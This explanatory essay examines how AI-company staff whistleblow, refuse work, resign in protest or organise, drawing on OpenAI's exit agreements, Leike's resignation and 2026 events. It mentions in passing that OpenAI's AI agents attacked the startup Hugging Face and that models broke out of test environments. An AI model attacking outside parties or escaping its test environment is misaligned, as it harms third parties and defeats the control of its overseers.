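# Whistleblowing and open refusal by AI company staff, and their effect on safety practice

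## What staff disclose or refuse, and which practices they try to change

A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their employees see things the public does not, such as test results for unreleased models, arguments over launch dates and the terms of customer contracts. Since 2018, some of these employees have passed such information to outsiders, refused work in front of their colleagues, or resigned and published their reasons. People dispute whether these acts change how the companies test, release and sell their models. Those who share worries about AI also disagree about whether an employee should speak out, stay and organise, or keep the matter inside the company.

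### Kinds of dissent

The usual academic definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Near and Miceli. Under this definition, present or former members of an organisation blow the whistle when they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. The practice does not have to break a law. The whistleblower judges it to be wrong, and managers may sincerely disagree. The whistleblower also lacks the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous launch is not a whistleblower. Scholars at the time disagreed about whether a complaint made inside the organisation should count. Near and Miceli included such complaints, arguing that nobody could know how much internal and external disclosures differed until someone had studied both.

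Near and Miceli also described whistleblowing as a process of four decisions. An observer decides whether something is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. It may fix the fault and still dismiss that person. They cited a 1981 survey of American federal employees in which about 80% named the chance of having an effect as one of the two things that mattered most in deciding whether to report. About 40% named protection from retaliation, meaning dismissal, lost pay, legal threats or exclusion for speaking up. Civil servants in 1981 are a rough guide to AI researchers now, but if the pattern holds, whether staff speak up will depend a lot on whether they think it will have an effect.

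Staff can dissent without disclosing anything. Open refusal means declining to do a task, sign an agreement or work on a project, and telling colleagues or the public why. A protest resignation means leaving and publicly giving an objection to the employer's conduct as the reason, which combines what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. An internal complaint goes to a manager, a compliance office or a hotline and stays within the company. In an anonymous leak, by contrast, someone passes inside information to an outsider, usually a journalist, who keeps the source's name from the public.

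One person may try several forms of disclosure or refusal in turn. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, looked at six cases in which the person's name is known and found that all six people had tried internal channels before going outside. Anonymous disclosure seems to be more common than named disclosure. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety, whereas AIWI had documented fewer named cases over nearly a decade. AIWI selected those 30 cases, so they don't show the total number of anonymous disclosures.

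### Four cases on the borders

David Robinson left OpenAI in 2026 after more than three years, in which he helped draft the company's safety rules and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In October he published an essay in *The Atlantic* arguing that the company's culture was not careful enough. He pointed to incidents such as the already public attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the startup Hugging Face, according to *'Not nearly careful enough'* (Financial Express, 2026). *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) separates whistleblowing from protest and calls protest outside the organisation "public protesting". Robinson's essay fits that label, and his departure was a protest resignation. The essay mostly added an insider's authority to facts that readers already had. It comes close to whistleblowing only where it describes how people at the company work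 day to day, which an outsider could not have known.

A leak to a journalist is harder to classify because the journalist withholds who the source is and why they talked. In October 2026, the Reuters article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited an unnamed person who said that Anthropic had become more open in its talks with outside evaluators. That person could have been an employee, an evaluator, or someone whose comments the company welcomed. A leak is whistleblowing if the source is a current or former member of the organisation and thinks the practice is wrong, but not if the source wants to flatter the employer or damage an internal rival.

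The third case is an employee who will not sign an exit agreement. Some companies have asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the industry's history of using confidentiality agreements to keep employees quiet. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, names OpenAI's restrictive agreements as an example. Someone who declines to sign and tells others why has openly refused, without disclosing anything about a model. If they then show the contract to a reporter, they are blowing the whistle on the contract itself. Declining to sign also leaves them free to criticise the company later.

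An employee may also write to an outside evaluator as part of the job. Since October 2026 six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have had access to Anthropic's internal systems. According to UA.News, in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Answering METR's questions is therefore ordinary work. If an engineer told METR that a team was wrong to skip a test, the message would still count as whistleblowing under Near and Miceli's definition, because they allowed for whistleblowers whose role prescribes the disclosure, such as internal auditors, and because METR can publish what it finds. It would probably fail a stricter definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, which requires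 the information to leave outside the normal channels. The broader definition is more useful here because it depends on whether the information reaches someone who can act on it, which is what matters.

### The practices at stake

Before a company releases a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for the risk that it escapes its developers' control. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for company staff, describes what the European Union's Code of Practice asks of the developers that have signed it. Evaluators should have enough computing power and staff, at least twenty business days with the model before release, and, where appropriate, a version with most of its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to give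 detailed information about them. The twenty days are a recommendation, and a company rushing to release a model has an incentive to allow fewer.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Ideally, its core is a list of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and if it cannot provide them, it pauses development or release. Actual frameworks are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Because of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", the graders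 could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The grades cover only the written frameworks, so a company with a high score could still ignore its own rules, and a low score doesn't rule out great care in practice.

A California law, SB 53, now gives developers' frameworks some legal force. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law applies this to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

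Companies also publish test reports, some at a model's launch and others periodically. These reports cover what tests the company ran, what it found and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Each company writes its own reports and decides what to include.

Independent evaluators, outside bodies with access to test a developer's models or examine its conduct, are meant to check that account. Their access varies widely. Reuters described three tiers at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though the company may remove certain details. METR is in the highest tier, with company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined material,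 and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. Experts told Reuters they were worried that the company still chooses its evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026, on restrictive terms. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish information from its talks with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The difference matters to an employee with something to report, because if OpenAI won't attest to what the employee tells Apollo and Apollo can't establish it independently, the public may learn only that the company declined to confirm something.

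The remaining practice is limiting whom a company sells to and for what uses. Companies set these limits in usage policies and contracts, and enforce them with filters that block some requests and by monitoring what customers do. Staff protests over military work have mostly been about these limits.

### Why outsiders need insiders

Anyone can question a released model, but its answers do not show which tests its developer skipped, what an earlier version did, or how the company uses models it has not released. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It presented evaluators' access as a way to narrow the gap between what it knows and what outsiders know.

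Reporting duties narrow the information gap a little further. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the company must first notice the incident and decide that it qualifies. If a report were false or incomplete, the people best placed to know would be the staff and few outside evaluators who had seen the underlying results. Staff also lack some information. *Call on AI Companies* says that neither insiders nor its authors know whether the companies' internal reporting systems work.

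### What staff can lose, and why companies need them

Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as equity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At such prices, an early employee's shares may be worth far more than their salary. Immigration status is another deterrent, because a foreign researcher on an American H-1B visa who loses the job generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Careers suffer as well. Of the people in AIWI's named cases, one was still out of work when AIWI wrote, and Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who had raised concerns about AI ethics research there. The law now forbids employers to impose some of these losses, but only for some staff and some disclosures.

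But the companies also need these people. In Near and Miceli's model, an organisation is more likely to punish a whistleblower it depends on very little, and an observer is more likely to report when other jobs are available. Both conditions favour a researcher with rare skills whom a competitor would hire within weeks. The companies also have reputations to protect. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public assessment, particularly where it affects their ability to recruit. A contractor who labels data may have seen as much as the researcher but has none of this protection.

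### Silence as a social norm

Staff keep quiet partly because of contracts and money, and very likely also because their colleagues keep quiet and seem to expect the same of them. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined such rules, or social norms, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). By her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a given type of situation, and if each of them prefers to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't.

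For AI staff, R might be "do not criticise the company's safety conduct in public". An engineer follows it as a norm if she keeps quiet because she expects her colleagues to keep quiet and thinks they would hold it against her if she did not. If she lost either belief, her preference would change. A habit does not depend on such beliefs. Bicchieri's example is brushing one's teeth, which people would go on doing if everyone else stopped. A private moral conviction is also unconditional, at least in principle, since a person who thinks killing is wrong does not base that view on how many others agree. A law has a written text and formal penalties, while people who break a norm face gossip, cold looks or exclusion, and sometimes no penalty.

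Bicchieri used the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm changes a choice. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Players who care only about their own payoff will defect whatever the other does. Those who follow a norm of cooperation, and expect the same of the other player, rank mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting alone third and cooperating alone last. Each player's best move now depends on the other's, and there are two stable outcomes instead of one. If the norm is silence rather than cooperation, the same staff with the same private opinions could settle into either general silence or general candour.

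A norm can also persist after people stop believing in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in Oregon in the early 1970s in which all the landlords surveyed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Staff in an office could likewise stay quiet even if most of them privately want to object, because each assumes the others are content.

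Staff may also stay silent for other reasons. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, a review of a later book by Bicchieri, points out that a single pattern of behaviour may rest partly on a norm and partly on people's independent reasons. One employee may fear a lawsuit, another may believe that publishing test results would help someone build a weapon, and a third may just go along with the others. Seeing a colleague speak out gives only the third a direct reason to reconsider. To find out how many staff are in each group, someone would have to ask them what they believe about one another as well as what they think themselves.

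The norm of silence is the shared expectation that staff do not criticise their employer's safety conduct in public. Open defiance breaks this norm first, but it may not change the company's practices at all. Managers consider competitors, investors and regulators when they decide whether to test for longer, delay a release or turn a customer away.

By September 2026, many AI company staff were saying in public what the norm of silence forbids. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic, then backed some of his claims under their own names. In July, more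 than 1,300 employees of several AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

It was less clear that company practice had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some work after their models broke out of test environments that summer. Nolan describes a pause in training and attributes it partly to growing concern among staff, while Huamani mentions only a pause in some evaluations. The pause began before Coxon's post. The week of the post, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

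## The case for speaking out and resigning in public

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued in an autumn 2026 episode that more people should hold AI companies to account, beginning with the companies' own staff. He wants staff to object "loudly and clearly" and sometimes to quit and speak up in public. He thinks such pressure has achieved a lot for the modest effort put into it, because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing and because the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

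The argument has four premises. Staff know things about AI systems that nobody outside knows. The people who handle internal complaints report to the people the complaints are about. Governments legislate more slowly than the technology advances. And companies fear losing staff and recruits. If all four are true, public objection by staff is one of the few ways to change what a company does within weeks. But someone could accept the first three and still doubt that public objection works. The main reason to expect it to work is that companies fear losing staff, and that premise has the least evidence behind it.

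### What insiders know and whom they can tell

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that AI companies had only weak obligations to tell governments what they knew about their systems' risks, and none to tell civil society. They argued that until governments oversaw AI companies effectively, staff would be among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

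SB 53's reporting duties have made the case for relying on insiders weaker than it was in 2024, but have not removed it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". OpenAI had fired all three from its safety teams the week before.

The letter's signatories also objected that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little help, because it mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They made four demands. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding benefits a person has already earned. Staff should have an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to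 regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets. Finally, companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, although staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists.

OpenAI answered that it already had such channels. Its spokesperson listed an anonymous hotline, question sessions with the board, and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's own safety leaders, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. The signatories had asked for a route to a regulator or an independent organisation, which none of these provides. William Saunders, one of the signatories, said the principles should let people get concerns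 addressed without having to trust the company to do it.

The strength of this objection depends on the complaint. A board committee can fairly judge a team leader who skipped a test, but it is less obviously independent when the complaint is about the chief executive's launch schedule. Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024, after an investigation into the board's attempt to remove him the previous November. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

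Not everyone found the letter persuasive. In *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Platformer warned readers not to expect shocking allegations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the letter, made only one specific complaint in the news article that accompanied it. He said "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories may have said so little because their agreements with their employers still barred them from saying more. Readers in June 2024 could not tell whether this was the reason or the signatories had little to reveal.

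Wiblin says there often won't be time to wait for legislation, though his leading example is about legislation. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington. Any order would lapse after 45 days, and states could no longer require safety plans, outside evaluations or incident reports. After heavy criticism online, the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law, though as Wiblin understood the offer, states would still have no power to stop a model's training. He asked Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure. Critics won a partial concession long before any legislature could have voted, which supports his point about speed. It is weaker evidence of staff influence, because much of the criticism he describes came from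 outside the company.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Advocates of speaking out most readily cite Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers. He joined the company in 2022 to work on AI governance and resigned in 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

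Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained the papers that OpenAI gave to departing staff. In a passage that Futurism quotes, she reported that the agreement barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The separation letter gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep that equity, according to a later Vox article that the blogger Hasnain reposted. Former staff could cash in their equity only at occasional sales, and some worried that OpenAI would exclude them from those sales.

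Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He kept his "freedom to speak up", as he put it in a quote published by Time. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but not publish its secrets.

He described his decision on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Piper's first report followed in mid-May 2024. On Saturday 18 May Altman apologised on X and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Four days later Vox published company documents signed by Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Gizmodo read them as a sign that Altman had known. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. If so, OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks before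 the press coverage without fixing it.

Staff questioned Altman, Kwon and another executive about the agreements at a company meeting that Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company would also remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and release past employees from it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The promise about equity, as worded, also protected Kokotajlo, so he apparently did not lose the money he had been ready to give up.

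OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing "a majority" of former staff but did not give a number. A LessWrong post published soon afterwards, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, complained that few people had publicly confirmed their release. AIWI, drawing on a LessWrong post, reports that more than 500 people were bound and only five were publicly confirmed as free. These figures make the withdrawal look ineffective, but Piper disagreed in the comments. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the announcement, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. Those who had signed earlier did not reliably get an email, but could get a release by asking.

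Other comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* help to explain the silence. One commenter's email from OpenAI lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so the commenter had to ask OpenAI for permission to say that it had existed. Another doubted that an email had any legal force, since the contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. OpenAI probably did release most people, and the low number of public confirmations is weak evidence against that. The exception for mutual agreements may still have mattered a good deal, because Piper thought it covered people who could say more about OpenAI than most: Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic.

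It is also uncertain how much more freely former staff could speak after OpenAI's concession. A former employee who had signed, and who later worked with METR, wrote that the threat of losing money had never affected their decisions. They thought researchers stayed quiet more because of confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. The concession removed one legal threat but left all of these in place, and it did not change how OpenAI tested or released any model.

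### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

AIWI presents its collection of cases to insiders as evidence of what speaking up can achieve, and reports some change at the company in all six of the named cases. Such a collection cannot show how often whistleblowers fail. Near and Miceli (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, complained that researchers had hardly studied what makes whistleblowers succeed in stopping wrongdoing. They thought it wrong to encourage whistleblowing without knowing something about this. They argued that success depends on the whistleblower's credibility and power, the quality of the evidence, the support of whoever receives the complaint, and how much the organisation depends on the practice in question.

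Kokotajlo had little formal power at OpenAI, and by then he had left, but he was hard to discredit. In their earlier paper, Near and Miceli described how an organisation can dismiss a complaint as "sour grapes", which is difficult when the person complaining has just risked most of his family's wealth. The evidence was a contract, and anyone could read it and see, without understanding machine learning, what was wrong with threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. The complaint also reached a journalist who later obtained the documents with the executives' signatures. Current employees had reason to care too, because they would face the same papers when they left.

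OpenAI also hardly depended on the clause. By its own account, it had never carried out the threat to take back anyone's vested equity. Removing the clause took a few emails and a new template for exit papers, and did not delay any products or lose the company any customers.

Getting a company to delay a model is much harder. Releases bring in revenue, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The evidence will usually be test results, which experts may interpret differently and staff cannot show to outsiders without breaking their contracts. The dispute over Bing went roughly like this, with an allegation, a denial and no document for readers to check. A reporter who receives such a complaint can publish it but will struggle to judge whether the model needs another month of testing.

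A person who complains about a model may have more standing than Kokotajlo did. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in the month Vox published the exit papers, certainly had more. He co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its total. To meet his complaint, the company would have had to take scarce computing power from other work. Instead, Transformer recounts, it closed the team the week he resigned and said it would integrate the members into its other research, six days before it dropped the exit clause.

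OpenAI therefore conceded to the junior researcher and not to the senior one. These are only two cases, and Leike published no documents, but the contrast suggests that how much the company must give up matters more than who asks. If so, quickly winning a change to a contract term is weak evidence that the same methods could delay a launch.

### Whether companies fear losing safety staff

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the company's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he was soon back in charge. A company can't easily defy nearly all its staff, so Wiblin's premise holds in this extreme case. But the staff used their power to bring back a chief executive, and Kokotajlo and Leike, along with two others whom Transformer counts among OpenAI's safety-minded staff, appear not to have signed. Wiblin's argument depends on executives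 worrying about much smaller groups, and about people whose work may slow the company down.

Kokotajlo estimated in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left within several months. If OpenAI had badly wanted to keep them, it could have given the Superalignment team the computing power it was short of. Instead, it closed the team. By June 2024 OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee. The resignations may have contributed to its creation, but the public record doesn't settle whether they did.

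The dismissals of autumn 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the premise. Two of the three researchers had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for that work. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said the company was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On either account, OpenAI decided it could do without three experienced safety researchers while the public was watching. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. However, OpenAI quickly announced that it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and still intended to bring in outside evaluators. It seems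 to have cared what its remaining staff, the press or lawmakers thought, though it is unclear which.

Competition for staff can also push a company to go faster. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, imagined in 2025 how rivals would react if Anthropic announced that it was slowing down. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says they would welcome the news as "good for our recruiting", because people who want to work at the frontier would join them instead. Karnofsky has an interest in concluding that his employer should keep going, but his point is plausible. It means that an executive who fears losing staff has to consider which staff, because a slower schedule might keep a safety researcher but lose two engineers.

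The best evidence in Wiblin's favour comes from September 2026. In the days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, some staff at the leading companies urged their top executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with it. All this happened within about a week, as fast as Wiblin's argument predicts. But the executives were also responding to a worldwide public reaction and to alarm over the Hugging Face attack, and Altman's offer depended on what competitors did. The Irish Times described pressures against slowing down, including planned share sales, the risk that an agreement between companies would break antitrust law,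 and competition from China.

Researchers would have to separate the fear of losing staff from these other pressures to show that it influences executives. Companies hold some of the necessary records, such as how many candidates turned down offers because of safety, what people said in exit interviews, and whether executives discussed either when they set a launch date. A court case or an outside evaluator with enough access might reveal these records. Researchers could also compare companies that face the same laws and customers to see whether those that lose more safety staff then spend longer on testing.

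Resignations over a single decision would be easier to interpret. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier. Signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many would resign. If several dozen of them resigned over one planned release, and OpenAI postponed it before regulators, customers or the press took an interest, that would be strong evidence for Wiblin's premise. If OpenAI released the model on schedule anyway, the premise would be much harder to defend.

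## The case for staying and organising inside the company

When an employee resigns over safety, the company has one fewer person who objects. Albert Hirschman analysed the general problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a firm, a political party or a state gets worse. The argument for staying at an AI company largely applies his analysis.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

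Members of a declining organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Leaving is quick and needs nobody's agreement, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong, not what. Members who complain can explain the fault in detail, but complaining takes effort and works only if managers have some reason to listen.

Hirschman noticed that exit (leaving) can weaken voice (complaining from within). The people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first and would complain hardest about it, but they are also the first to leave if they have a good alternative. The members who stay mind least, so complaints fade as the organisation gets worse. His starting example was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly although trucks competed with it for freight. The customers who would have made the most trouble switched to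 trucks, and the managers had little need to win them back because they could count on the state to cover their losses.

A safety researcher whom a rival would hire within weeks is in much the same position as those customers. Whether an AI company resembles the railway depends on how much losing such people hurts it, and this is the premise of Wiblin's argument with the least evidence. Unless these losses hurt it a lot, resignations mostly spare the company some arguments.

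Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean not obedience but an attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice first. Managers can safely ignore someone who will never leave, so loyal members have influence only if they might eventually go. Voice is therefore strongest where people can leave but would prefer not to. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when they signed a letter demanding Altman's return and saying they might move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. Because the threat was believable, hardly anyone had to leave.

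Hirschman also considered organisations whose products affect everyone, including people who have left. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among the public school's graduates, and a researcher who resigns because AI might escape human control is no safer from it afterwards. Hirschman wrote that the real choice for such people is between voice from inside and voice from outside. He also warned that the worse the organisation becomes, the more convinced those who stay may be that they must remain to prevent something worse still, and this reasoning can keep them there indefinitely.

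### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a research group has 100 members, and 28 of them are dissenters who will object openly to unsafe practices and keep objecting. If six of the dissenters resign and the company replaces them with people who have no strong view, the dissenters' share of the group falls from 28% to 22%.

That could matter a lot if the group has a tipping point, a share of dissenters beyond which it moves to a new norm. In an experiment by the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues, the tipping point was about 25%. If the same figure held in this group, which is a large assumption, six resignations would have lowered the dissenters' share from above 25% to below it.

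The calculation also assumes that none of the people who stay change their minds. If the six resign in public and their example turns *c* colleagues into committed dissenters, the new share is (22 + *c*)%. Three converts bring it back to 25%, and six, an average of one per resignation, restore the original 28%. Six people are fewer than 8% of the 78 non-dissenters in the group, so this could happen. A quiet resignation will rarely convert anyone, so on these assumptions it nearly always shrinks the share.

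In at least one clear case, an employee who was leaving led a colleague to stay and organise. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, had considered not returning from maternity leave because of Google's work for the Israeli military. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, a colleague who was leaving on ethical grounds put her in touch with a union effort inside the company. She stayed another year and helped to run it.

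Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had a much larger effect, but it is harder to measure. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, both voiced their fears publicly that week. Yet The Irish Times reported that one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". If that was typical, he mostly prompted people who already dissented to speak openly. In the illustration, his departure would still lower the share, but the colleagues who remained would be more willing to speak.

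Commentators who fear AI disagree about whether such resignations do more good than harm. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opposes a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which safety-minded staff quit whatever their rivals do. As Mowshowitz summarises his reasoning in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would most like a worldwide pause in AI development but doubts that it will happen. Without a pause, he thinks, a good outcome depends on having people inside the companies who take the risks seriously, and a campaign that persuades those people to quit would ruin the chance of it. Mowshowitz agrees that this would be true if they all left, but doubts that it is true of a few more departures. He thinks people who quit while raising the alarm plainly help to win support for a pause.

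Their disagreement is therefore partly about how likely a pause is. Someone who expects one soon should care most about public attention, while someone who expects the race to continue should worry more about who will take part when a company decides whether a model is safe.

### What organisers propose

Two days after Coxon's post, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had begun as an informal side project to help workers secure stronger safeguards and hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin acknowledged that many staff were wondering whether to leave too, and urged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". By November the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise, according to a post by Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

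The post sets out the most detailed plan so far for what organised staff might do. Alexander doesn't think they need an official union, which in the United States usually has to win a secret ballot. Two or more people acting together would be enough to start, and they could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

One of his proposals is collective refusal. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to switch to a looped transformer, a model design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so does more of its reasoning where people cannot read it. The company could easily replace a single researcher who refused to work on the project, but if most of the team refused, it would have to negotiate or wait.

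Managers would probably answer that Anthropic would build the design first. Alexander's remedy is a matching promise, in which OpenAI's staff would ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if their own company built it, and both groups would refuse if the answer was yes. Each group's refusal would then put its employer at much less of a disadvantage, because the main rival would be held back too. This has the same structure as Bicchieri's game of conditional cooperation, in which refusing makes sense for each side only if it expects the other to refuse as well.

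Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead. Each group would also need to know whether the other was keeping its promise. A looped design would be a trade secret, and staff confidentiality agreements would usually forbid telling a competitor's employees about it. The scheme would work better for things outsiders can check, such as a release date or the presence of an independent evaluator.

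He also wants staff to hold companies to promises they have already made. A staff organisation could demand, for example, that a company bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access by a fixed date, and protest publicly if it did not. Executives who mean what they say might welcome this, since rivals and governments would have more reason to believe them. This seems the easiest of his proposals to carry out, because the demand is specific and the company has already agreed to it in principle.

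Organising inside the company depends on staff being hard to replace. Alexander thinks any AI company would want to talk if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave. That may be true of the people who train the next model, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October suggests that those most likely to object have less leverage. An organisation made up only of safety staff would have good information but limited power, so it would need to recruit engineers whose main interest is not safety. Alexander suggests starting with the automation of AI research, which threatens the engineers' jobs as well.

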